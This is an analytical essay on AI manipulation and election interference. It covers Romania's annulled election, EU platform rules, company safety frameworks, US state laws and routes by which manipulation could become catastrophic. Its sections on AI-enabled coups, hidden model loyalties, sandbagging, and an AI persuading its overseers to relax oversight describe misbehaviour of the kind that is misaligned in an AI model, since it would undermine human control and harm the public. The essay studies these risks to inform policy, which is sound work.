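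Nobody has shown that the campaign changed the result. By the official count, Georgescu won about 2.12 million votes and the third-placed candidate 1.77 million. To have put him in the second round, the campaign must have won him between about 230,000 and 350,000 votes, or 11% to 17% of his total, depending on whom it took them from. It could conceivably have done so on an app that millions of Romanians use, but many people had their own reasons to vote for him. The runner-up, Elena Lasconi, also campaigned against the political establishment, which suggests that voters' frustration was real.

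The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, considers annulment a last resort. Green European Journal explains that the commission wants evidence that irregularities affected the outcome, and doubts that campaign messages alone could justify annulment. The Romanian decision looks weak by that standard. The European Court of Human Rights rejected Georgescu's complaint mainly because the right to free elections that he relied on covers elections to legislatures, not to a presidency with powers as limited as Romania's. It never assessed the evidence, so it didn't settle whether the annulment was justified.

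The annulment shows that a corrupted election can be remedied, but the remedy has serious drawbacks. In a poll soon afterwards, 62% of Romanians thought it was a bad decision. By January 2026, Georgescu was the country's most trusted politician in another poll, at 36%. If the interference was meant to destroy trust in institutions, the annulment may have helped it succeed.

The AI Act's bans and most of the political advertising rules did not yet apply in 2024. Today the unlabelled paid videos and the hidden sponsors would breach EU law as well as Romanian law, whether or not they changed any votes. That would make it easier to fine those responsible, but it would not settle whether a court should cancel an election.

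### The case against TikTok

The DSA did apply to very large platforms in 2024. The Commission ordered TikTok to preserve its data on the election and opened formal proceedings that December. Hodea (2026) reports in *TikTok riscă o amendă de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri* that the case was still open on 8 October 2026, when Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said the company risked a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission had made no finding against TikTok and was still asking it for evidence. It was also examining TikTok's conduct in other European elections.

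TikTok reported under the disinformation code that it removed six covert networks aimed specifically at Romanians in 2024, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). Hodea adds that TikTok took down more than 5,500 items about the elections for breaking its rules. These numbers are hard to judge without knowing how much TikTok missed or how many people saw the items before they were removed.

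The Commission can decide this case without knowing how anyone voted, because the legal question is whether TikTok managed the risk properly. But the case has taken nearly two years, far longer than the few weeks of an election campaign. In November 2026, EU regulators accused TikTok of breaking EU rules through its "rabbit hole" effect (Sîrbu, 2026, *UE acuză TikTok că încalcă regulile europene cu efectul „vizuină de iepure”*), but that accusation does not appear to settle the election case.

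The European Democracy Shield, which the Commission presented in November 2025, is partly an attempt to respond faster. It is a plan rather than a law, and contains no new ban on manipulation. Its main institution is the European Centre for Democratic Resilience, which is supposed to help EU countries detect threats to elections and strengthen their defences. The Centre could help governments piece together evidence of an operation like the one with 5,000 personas, if they share what they know. Running elections remains a national responsibility, so neither the Centre nor the Commission could have decided for Romania whether to annul its election.

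### Bringing chatbots under the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA. It was the first AI chatbot to be designated this way, according to Hajdari (2026) in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* states that OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to elections.

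ChatGPT's search feature has 159.1 million users in the EU (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*), but many conversations with ChatGPT involve no web search. It is unclear how far the DSA designation covers these conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include in its risk assessment.

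The designation's usefulness against manipulation could depend on whether it covers ChatGPT's conversations as well as its search results. Someone who asks ChatGPT for the latest polls is using a search engine, but that may not be true of someone who spends an evening arguing with it about immigration. The persuasion experiments tested something much closer to the evening of argument. It would be odd if OpenAI had to assess the risk from the links ChatGPT shows but not from the conversation around them.

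Article 25 also doesn't apply under the designation, because it covers online platforms but not search engines. If ChatGPT generated messages begging users to stay, an authority would have to rely on consumer law or the AI Act. The underlying model may not be scrutinised separately under both the DSA and the AI Act. Under a recital of the AI Act, a model built into a designated search engine is presumed to meet that Act's corresponding duties on systemic risk, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. This presumption would be harmless if the DSA assessment were thorough, but a narrow assessment that ignored conversations could leave their risks unassessed under either law.

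OpenAI announced this summer that it would let companies advertise in ChatGPT across Europe. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the company will have to include its advertising system in the risk assessment and publish a searchable archive of the ads. The archive would show who paid for an ad beside an answer, but it would not reveal bias in the answer itself.

Outside researchers may be better placed to find such a bias. The DSA lets approved researchers request data from designated services to study systemic risks. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, is already using this right to examine whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Researchers could ask OpenAI for data on how ChatGPT answers questions about candidates, and whether its answers differ between languages or groups of users. That would provide some of the missing field evidence on popular assistants, though private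 conversations are among the most sensitive data a company holds.

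## How AI companies and US state laws classify manipulation

The EU's code of practice requires its signatories to assess manipulation, but several of them leave it out of their own lists of severe risks. These lists appear in safety frameworks, in which a company names the dangerous capabilities it will test for and explains what it will do if a model has them, which can include delaying or stopping a release. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

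### OpenAI's four levels of persuasion

OpenAI (2023) made persuasion one of four risks in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act on their own. It reasoned that strong persuasion normally takes a lot of human effort, such as a personal conversation or a polished podcast, and that with a model it could take almost none. It therefore graded models by the kind of human persuasion they could match.

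| Level | What the model can do | Why OpenAI drew the line there |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Match a low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little effect |
| Medium | Match a typical opinion piece, or a conversation with a random person | It would help scammers, biased journalists and election campaigns, like a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
| High | Match a "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
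| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | It would be a weapon for controlling countries and extracting secrets |

OpenAI could release a model only if safeguards kept its risk rating at medium or below, and it could not keep developing a model whose rating stayed at critical even with safeguards.

OpenAI admitted that the levels were speculative. The high level is especially hard to test because a politician or preacher who changes opinion across a country relies on followers and a reputation as well as good arguments. In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o a borderline medium. The models of 2026 are much more persuasive than a conversation with a random person, since they beat even champion debaters in text chats. If OpenAI had kept these levels, it would now have to decide whether to rate such models high, and whether it could still sell a model with that rating.

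### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI removed persuasion from the second version of its framework in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company says it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In the framework itself, OpenAI adds that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and mentions its work on a technical standard for showing where content comes from and its support for bills on the same subject in Florida and California.

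Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be changing its approach and might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. The measures OpenAI lists are useful, but they don't replace the old levels, which determined whether OpenAI could release a model at all. The ban on political campaigning, for example, only restricts what customers may do with a model.

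The article also quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who was glad to see an update but criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (those given extra training for a particular purpose). Such tests would have mattered for persuasion too, since extra training made a small model much more persuasive in the British experiments.

OpenAI's formal reason for the removal is that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". OpenAI doesn't specify which of the five criteria persuasion fails.

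### Manipulation against the five criteria

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Does manipulation meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable path from the capability to severe harm | Yes |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Doubtful |
| Severe | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Only in extreme scenarios |
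| Net new | An outcome that was out of reach with the tools of 2021, at that scale, at that cost or for those people | Arguably |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly repair | Disputed |

AI manipulation easily meets OpenAI's **plausible** criterion, which requires that someone can identify a path to severe harm and that advanced AI makes it possible. The path doesn't have to be likely. If fake economists talked a finance minister out of a bank rescue, as in the earlier example, the collapse could cost a large economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

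Researchers have measured persuasion in tens of thousands of people, but they can't yet use those measurements to predict harm. Changes in opinion did not predict who would sign a petition, and the effect on a population depends heavily on how many people the AI reaches. OpenAI's tests for biological weapons are also indirect, since they include questions such as how to fix a failed laboratory procedure. But a novice who gets no useful help in the laboratory will probably fail to make the weapon, while a mildly persuasive assistant could still change an election if enough people use it.

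The **severe** criterion excludes most of what people fear from manipulation. A stolen election doesn't count if it kills nobody and destroys no property, however long the winner stays in power. A campaign that started a war would count. So might one that turned millions of people against a vaccine during a pandemic, though it would be hard to say how many of the deaths were due to AI. OpenAI says it set the threshold high on purpose, so that the worst risks get the most attention. This choice sets priorities but leaves open how much damage manipulation below the threshold could do.

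Although governments ran propaganda campaigns long before 2021, OpenAI could still count the outcome of a campaign as **net new** if the same people could not have achieved it before at that scale or cost. A small group that swung an election by holding a million private conversations would meet this condition. The influence operations that OpenAI has exposed so far would not, because the company found that the most successful ones were much like those from before AI.

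Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion is the only technical ground he can find for leaving persuasion out of OpenAI's framework. He accepts that a company has less need to prepare for a harm if people can deal with it after it starts. But he objects that people who have been successfully persuaded no longer wish to undo it. A sufficiently persuasive model could even convince people that it wasn't very persuasive. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's concerns about persuasion are "mundane and reversible", but doubts that the threat will stay that way.

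His argument is strong for a model at the old critical level but much weaker for today's models. In the contests with human experts, most of the AI's effect had worn off within ten months. But the framework exists to prepare for models that nobody has built yet, so the critical level is what matters here. OpenAI has also been less strict about another risk, AI self-improvement. It tracks that risk partly because a sudden acceleration in AI research is "potentially irremediable", even though most of the harm would come indirectly, from what the improved models then did.

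On a strict reading, OpenAI had good grounds to stop tracking persuasion, mainly because of the severity and measurability criteria. Leaving persuasion off its list of research categories is harder to defend. OpenAI created this second list for risks that don't meet the criteria but need more study, and it includes nuclear weapons and models that deliberately do badly in safety tests. Mowshowitz asked o3, an OpenAI model, to assess the decision, and it recommended making persuasion at least a research category.

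### Google's exploratory threshold

Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite five months after OpenAI's change, adding harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. The current threshold is in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. Google uses "harmful manipulation" more narrowly there than its researchers do, to mean the misuse of highly manipulative models in ways that could cause large-scale harm.

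A model reaches the threshold if its conversations with people can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in specified high-stakes situations. This must also be reasonably likely to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI.

Persuasiveness alone is therefore not enough to reach the threshold. In Google DeepMind's study, Gemini 3 Pro changed how people invested imaginary money. To reach the threshold, it would need to have a similar effect in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as the likely result. Google concluded in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro that the model had not reached it. The threshold contains no figure for a "substantial" change, so outsiders can't easily tell how close the model came.

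Google calls the threshold exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk has only just begun, and it warns that the wording may change a lot. Manipulation has only this one threshold. For some other risks, including biological weapons, the April version added a lower level for harm that is significant but less than severe. A model that could do that much harm through manipulation would not trigger comparable safeguards under the framework.

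Google recommends the same level of security against theft for a highly manipulative model as for one that gives serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It advises against more expensive security because it assumes that manipulation does its harm more slowly and that society can defend itself. These assumptions are reasonable for a propaganda campaign but seem less safe for the manipulation of one powerful official, where the public may not know there is anything to defend against.

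Google could still release a model that reached the threshold if it judged that safeguards had made the remaining risk acceptable. In making that judgement, it may consider whether other companies already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards. That may nearly always be true for persuasion, though it might seldom be for biological weapons. The persuasion threshold could therefore restrain Google very little.

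### One company, two lists

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, for regulators. It covers manipulation as a systemic risk because the EU's code requires it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which it wrote for its own use, does not include manipulation, but the company stressed that this earlier framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

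In the newer document, OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference. Unlike the EU's definition, OpenAI's does not cover the distortion of beliefs or mention high-stakes decision-makers. The document describes three tiers of capability each for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI also estimates the probability and severity of those three risks, but has not yet done so for manipulation.

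OpenAI argues that monitoring a model after its release is often a better defence against manipulation than testing it beforehand. The argument has some merit, because an influence operation depends on accounts and audiences that no test of a model can reveal. But monitoring can't help a company decide whether to release a model. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the code, which requires signatories to test for manipulation and set measurable tiers. OpenAI's public document is only a summary, so the company may have told the EU's AI Office more.

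Anthropic's May 2025 policy recognised that very persuasive models might be dangerous, but described the capability as "not yet sufficiently understood to include in the current commitments", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July still has no threshold for persuasion. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the company's proposals for regulation named a similar list of catastrophic risks, which also left out manipulation.

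Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk could cover manipulation, because it includes the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", which a manipulation campaign could conceivably cause. The policy also treats manipulation as a warning sign that an AI may be escaping human control. To show that a model won't commit sabotage, a developer might need evidence that it doesn't tend to deceive or manipulate its users. A model that misleads people for its own purposes therefore falls under the policy, while Anthropic's usage rules cover cases where a customer tells a model to mislead voters.

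| Framework | Date | Is manipulating the public a listed risk? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | Yes, with four levels |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | April 2025 | No |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | Yes, without tiers |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | April 2026 | Yes, with one exploratory threshold |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | July 2026 | No |
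| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | As described in July 2026 | Yes |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | July 2025 | No |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | August 2025 | Not as a separate category |

Meta starts with catastrophic outcomes and works out what a model would have to do to cause them. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta considers only risks that are plausible, catastrophic, net new and irreparable, and the most urgent ones it identified were cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's criteria influenced its own. xAI, the maker of Grok, sorts risks into malicious use and loss of control. It counts a tendency to deceive users as a concern, but it defines catastrophic misuse by expected deaths and economic damage, which a successful propaganda campaign might not cause.

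### A Chinese test of persuasion

The Future of Life Institute found no published framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba, three leading Chinese developers. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, wrote one with the consultancy Concordia AI. It lists persuasion and manipulation among seven severe risks and sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. In July 2025 the laboratory put most of the models it tested in the yellow zone for persuasion, which calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release.

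In February 2026, the laboratory published new tests in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). In the first, called attitude reversal, ten recent models tried to change the opinion of another language model, which played a voter. In the second, the ten models tried to manipulate how a language model voted.

| Persuading model | Average opinion shift | Moved the opinion at all | Changed the vote |
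|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.21 | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.87 | 98.8% | 77.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 4.37 | 90.7% | 91.7% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 3.64 | 82.2% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.69 | 82.6% | 65.3% |

The success rates for opinions look alarming partly because even the smallest shift in the intended direction counts as a success. The models also rank differently on the two tests. Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance, moved opinions least often but changed the most votes. Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly small ByteDance model that anyone can download, changed more votes than Claude or GPT-5.2, so these results are little evidence that only the largest models are dangerous.

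The main limitation is that the models were trying to persuade other language models, not people. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that the target models gave in easily, and blame training that rewards them for pleasing users. People haven't had that training, so a voter who has supported one party for thirty years may be harder to persuade. The laboratory's earlier experiments tested persuasion on people, using nine controversial topics. They found that more capable models were more persuasive, while weaker ones sometimes hardened people's original views. The new percentages can't be compared with those results, or with the shifts of around ten points in the British experiments.

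The definition is also very broad. Liu, Yu and colleagues treat a significant change of opinion as evidence of successful "persuasion and manipulation", especially if the methods were unfair. But the scores don't separate unfair methods from good arguments, so a model that changed opinions honestly would be rated as dangerous as one that changed them by lying.

The researchers also trained two target models to resist persuasion, using 9,566 records of how people behave. The average opinion shift fell from 3.56 to 1.34 in the smaller model and from 3.29 to 1.68 in the larger, and the training didn't harm their general abilities. If people let AI agents shop or negotiate for them, other people's agents will try to persuade those agents. This training could help them resist, but it doesn't protect human voters.

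### What counts as a catastrophe in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. A risk counts as catastrophic under the law only if it meets conditions on both the amount of harm and its cause.

The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it, from a single incident. The model must have contributed materially to it in one of three ways:

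- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something else without oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

Manipulation is not on this list, so it counts only if it takes one of the listed forms. Fraud is the most likely form, because the law treats taking money under false pretences as theft.

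| Hypothetical case | Enough harm? | Listed cause? |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign government's chatbots decide an election | No deaths and no lost property | No |
| A chatbot encourages 60 users to kill themselves over a year | Enough deaths, but probably not a single incident | Probably not |
| An AI-generated rumour wipes $5 billion off a bank's share price | No, a fall in share value doesn't count | No |
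| AI agents run a scam on their own and take $1.2 billion | Yes, if the whole scam is one incident | Yes, theft |

The law does not cover even the scam if people supervise it closely, as the human scammers in Cambodia seem to have done. The law is therefore more likely to cover an AI that defrauds people by itself than a criminal who uses AI to defraud the same people of the same amount.

Lawmakers narrowed the definition as the bill went through the legislature, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. They added the exemption for losses in share value, along with exemptions for lawful activity by the federal government and for information that is publicly available in much the same form. The last exemption was probably meant for material such as chemistry textbooks, but it could also cover a model that repeats propaganda someone has already published.

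New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 applied only to harms involving at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It covered a wider range of crimes than California's law, but one clause would have made manipulation difficult to include. When another person's action caused the harm, the harm counted only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor in it and the action was foreseeable and preventable. Manipulation nearly always works through another person's action, because somebody has to believe the message and then act on it. Later amendments brought the Act close to California's definition, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

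Under California's law, a developer must report an incident in which a model deceives the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law has no similar requirement for when a model deceives the public.

Both laws allow a company to treat manipulation as catastrophic, but they give it little reason to. When Anthropic announced its compliance framework for California in December 2025, it listed the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, Anthropic (2026) described the same framework as also covering harmful manipulation. The EU's code requires that addition, though California's definition does not, and the European Commission was about to gain the power to enforce the rules behind the code.

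## The case for and against treating societal destabilisation as catastrophic

California's definition of a catastrophe counts deaths and lost property. People who want manipulation treated as an extreme risk often fear a different harm, in which a society can no longer settle its disputes peacefully or protect its members. The usual name for this, societal destabilisation, could describe almost any bad year in politics, so it helps to look for observable signs:

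- **Rejected elections.** The losers and a large part of the public refuse to accept a result, and act on that refusal.
- **Political violence.** Riots, assassinations or armed clashes over politics become more common.
- **Paralysed institutions.** Governments, courts, banks or hospitals can't do what a crisis requires in time.

Low trust and bitter arguments don't count by themselves.

Destabilisation isn't always catastrophic. Romania annulled a presidential election in December 2024 but elected a president five months later. In Côte d'Ivoire, however, about 3,000 people died in the months after President Laurent Gbagbo refused to accept his defeat in 2010. That many deaths would meet OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. A breakdown of political order can therefore be catastrophic, but Gbagbo had soldiers and did not need AI. It is much less clear that AI manipulation could cause such a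 breakdown.

These signs would also miss one of the worst cases. If a ruler used AI to win an election unfairly and everyone believed the result, nobody would protest and the country would look stable.

### Four routes to catastrophe

| Route | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Failed crisis response | (1) Surviving a major crisis requires most people to act on reliable information. (2) AI manipulation could destroy the trust this depends on. (3) A major crisis strikes before trust recovers. | People die whom a working response would have saved |
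| Seizure of power | (1) A coup needs the cooperation of many people. (2) AI could win them over or replace them. (3) Nobody could then remove the new rulers. | A small group rules permanently |
| Manipulated decision-maker | (1) A few people can start a war or an economic collapse. (2) AI could manipulate one of them into doing so. (3) Nobody would stop the decision in time. | War or collapse |
| Relaxed oversight | (1) Human oversight is what stops a dangerous AI from doing catastrophic harm. (2) The AI could persuade its overseers to relax it. (3) The AI would then do that harm. | Loss of human control |

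All the premises of a route must be true for its conclusion to follow, so the likelihood of the conclusion depends mostly on the most doubtful premise. Suppose two premises are each 80% likely and the third is 5% likely even if those two are true. The conclusion is then about 3% likely (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.05). Proving the first two premises would raise that only to 5%, while evidence that made the third 50% likely would raise it to 32%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable ones for any of the four routes.

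### A society that can't respond to a crisis

The argument about crisis response comes from research on "epistemic security". *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a society's ability to protect the ways it produces, distributes and assesses reliable information. In *Exploring epistemic security*, Seger imagines someone who gets an emergency text about a likely nuclear strike on the nearest city and first thinks it's probably fake. The warning is useless if millions of people think the same.

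*Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) describes a September 2025 meeting of 30 experts to work out how crises like this might unfold. In one of their scenarios, a hostile state spreads exaggerated but partly true stories about British banks. Some small, real thefts from accounts then come to light, and people take the official reassurances for a cover-up. Deepfakes of trusted financial figures add to the panic, and everyone tries to withdraw money at once, overwhelming the banking systems. Banks are especially good targets for manipulation because even a sound bank may fail if enough of its customers think it will.

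The weakest premise is that manipulation could destroy enough trust to cause a catastrophe. In 2019, false rumours on WhatsApp led customers of Metro Bank, a British lender, to withdraw their money, but the bank stayed solvent. Before the 2024 riots in Southport, officials were slow to release information about an attack, and invented stories about the attacker's identity spread before they did. The riots spread to other towns, but the police contained them in little more than a week. After a stabbing in Belfast in June 2026, false images of the victim circulated and disorder followed. The consultancy Crest Advisory found that experts broadly expect Britain's emergency services to handle the immediate response to a crisis well, though it warned against complacency. Manipulation did damage in these cases without disabling the institutions that had to respond, and rumours like these can spread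 without AI.

*Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (Seger, 2023) argues that the level of epistemic security a society needs is rising along with the risks it faces. This argument doesn't require epistemic security to be declining, and Seger accepts that in some ways the world is more epistemically secure than ever, because good information is so easy to produce and share.

Vaccination shows how this could happen. If a vaccine blocks infection completely, the share of people who have to take it to stop a disease is

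*1 − 1 ÷ (number of people each patient would infect if nobody were immune)*

To stop a disease that each patient passes to three others, about 67% of people must be immune. If each patient passes it to ten others, the share rises to 90%. The same level of trust can therefore be enough for one disease and too low for another. A country where 70% of people trust the health authorities enough to accept the vaccine can stop the less contagious disease but not the more contagious one. Near the threshold, a little manipulation could also have a large effect. A campaign that lowered acceptance from 70% to 65% would let the less contagious disease keep spreading, while one that lowered it from 95% to 90% would not.

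So manipulation seems more likely to make another catastrophe worse than to be one itself. That's still a reason to take it seriously, particularly for anyone already worried about engineered pandemics.

### Seizing and keeping power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove an old obstacle to dictatorship. Anyone who wants to seize a country needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and they may refuse. AI systems that replaced them could be built to obey one leader. Someone could also give the systems a loyalty hidden from their users. Or a small group could keep the most powerful systems for itself and use them for planning, hacking and persuasion.

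The severity is easy to accept, since a regime that doesn't need its citizens' cooperation could last a very long time. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that even autocrats have had to keep some popular support because they depended on people for taxes, work and military service. A state that got its money and its soldiers from AI would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

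The weakest part of this route, as an argument about manipulation, is the claim that AI could secure the cooperation a plotter needs, because replacing soldiers would help a plotter far more than persuading them. There is also little evidence yet about secret loyalties. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but Bengio and colleagues say that nobody has established whether such tampering would work in practice.

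Persuasion might matter more before and after the coup, for example to discredit true reports of it. Seger mentions Gabon, where claims that a video was faked helped to justify an attempted coup. But a government worried about a coup carried out with AI should first control who can command AI systems in its army and civil service, because limiting how persuasive chatbots may be would do little to stop a general with a large force of obedient drones.

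### Manipulating one decision-maker

In December 2016, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, responded to a fake news story in which Israel threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. He wrote on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry said the story was false, and the incident had no further consequences.

This incident supports the premise that even a crude fake can deceive a powerful official. It also shows why the route as a whole is doubtful. The minister only posted a tweet, and there are usually colleagues, procedures and time to check before an angry minister can start a war. The weakest premise is that all of these safeguards would fail at once.

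AI could weaken such checks by making them less independent. Suppose a minister has five advisers, each with a 50% chance of spotting a false report. If they check separately, the chance that all five miss it is about 3% (0.5⁵). If they all believe the same AI assistant, and it is no better than they are at spotting false reports, the chance is 50%. Real advisers would fall somewhere between these extremes, but the gap is large enough to give governments a good reason not to rely on one assistant.

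The evidence usually cited against the risk of AI persuasion is of little use for judging campaigns that target one person. Covert campaigns struggle to find an audience, but this kind needs to reach only its target and can continue for months. The experiments don't resolve the question either, because most participants were members of the public with nobody to consult and little at stake.

### Persuading people to relax oversight

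An AI seeking more freedom than its developers allowed might try to persuade them to grant it, for example by arguing that a safety test was flawed or that a competitor was about to overtake them. OpenAI's safety framework lists effective oversight by people and other AI systems as one way to show that an untrustworthy model can't do severe harm. But Mowshowitz suggests that a sufficiently persuasive model might convince other AIs as well as people, in which case adding an AI supervisor might not help much.

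People can relax control over a model even when nobody has tried to persuade them. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a companion, and the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days. Users' attachment to a model can therefore change what its developer does with it. But the decision did no catastrophic harm, and keeping a popular product on sale isn't the same as switching off a safety system.

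The most doubtful premise is that a model could win over overseers who, unlike most targets of manipulation, expect it to try. These overseers can also set up controls that no argument can change, such as requiring approval from two people who have never talked to the model, or keeping the model off the internet. Such precautions work only if the company keeps them when they become expensive.

This route also depends on the AI having harmful aims of its own, so it belongs under the risk of losing control of AI. Most companies already list that risk, so they could test for this kind of persuasion without creating a new risk category. The test would have to measure how well the model influences trained staff who can change its permissions, rather than how well it changes voters' opinions.

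### Harm that builds up without a single event

Each of these routes leads to a recognisable disaster. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that AI could also cause many smaller harms that weaken a civilisation until an otherwise manageable shock destroys it. Its example is set in 2040, when manipulation has polluted public debate, surveillance has eroded trust and automation has destabilised the economy. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer believe official information turn on each other.

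Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower decline with no final shock. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people to work, buy things and take part. As AI takes over these roles, the pressure to serve people weakens. Manipulation makes this change harder to resist, because companies and states that benefit from it can use AI to influence public opinion. They also think that AI could invent and test harmful ideas faster than people can learn to recognise them. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep spreading one that few people still believed, though someone would presumably have to pay to run those systems.

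The main question is whether societies repair the damage faster than it builds up. Suppose a hypothetical index of social damage on which 40 means collapse, with AI adding 5 points a year and society repairing a fifth of the total. Damage levels off at 25, where a year's repairs equal the new harm, so collapse never comes. If society's ability to repair then falls to a tenth a year, damage rises from 25 towards 50 and passes 40 after about nine years, even though AI does no more harm each year than before.

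Kasirzadeh thinks a society's ability to repair itself falls, because each disruption weakens the institutions that would deal with the next. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that her scenario and Kulveit's contain only feedback that makes matters worse, so society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. This is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries and says that researchers still need ways to tell when a society is losing the ability to correct itself. But she doesn't show that damage would build up faster than society could repair it, which is the weakest premise of her argument. She also leaves others to work out how much damage would be critical.

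Kasirzadeh cites COVID-19 as proof that a local problem can quickly become a global one. The pandemic is also evidence that societies can recover from such a crisis, since millions of people died but most governments, markets and supply chains survived.

### Small effects and adaptable societies

Sceptics point out that the measured effects of AI persuasion are modest and fade, and that nobody has shown it changing an election result. They are right that this evidence doesn't predict a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues say that AI has probably helped people run influence operations on a larger scale, but we can't infer from this how many minds those operations changed.

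A small average effect can still be terrible in a society already close to violence. During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the radio station RTLM urged its listeners to kill the Tutsi minority. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages that had good reception with villages where hills blocked the signal. He estimated that the broadcasts accounted for about 10% of participation in the violence, or some 51,000 perpetrators. Other scholars think radio mattered less. Even if his figure is right, the other 90% would have taken part anyway, and the genocide depended on a government and militias that organised it. On his estimate, propaganda made an existing catastrophe much larger. AI manipulation would most plausibly contribute to a catastrophe in the same way.

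A second objection is that societies adapt. People learned to ignore spam, and they may learn to distrust friendly strangers who offer opinions about an election. Jedlička's work supports this objection, because he expects people to organise against AI and to react badly when they feel pushed. But he also thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could set off major social conflict, so resistance might prevent a slow decline but cause another kind of destabilisation.

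Adaptation can also go too far. People who have learned that any video may be fake are harder to fool, but they are also less likely to believe a real video that warns them of danger.

### The missing threshold

Nobody knows how persuasive a model must be to threaten a society, so critics conclude that a company can't sensibly base its release decisions on that risk.

The reply is that companies already act on uncertain evidence about biological weapons. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI applied extra safeguards to two products in 2025 as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that they could help a novice do severe harm. Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the relevant capability level.

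That is a good answer to anyone who wants certainty before acting, but the same rule would work badly for persuasion. Hardly any developer could rule out that its leading model might help manipulate a population, so the extra safeguards would apply to nearly every release. This might be good policy, but the safeguards would become a permanent duty, and the rule couldn't distinguish a dangerous model from its predecessor.

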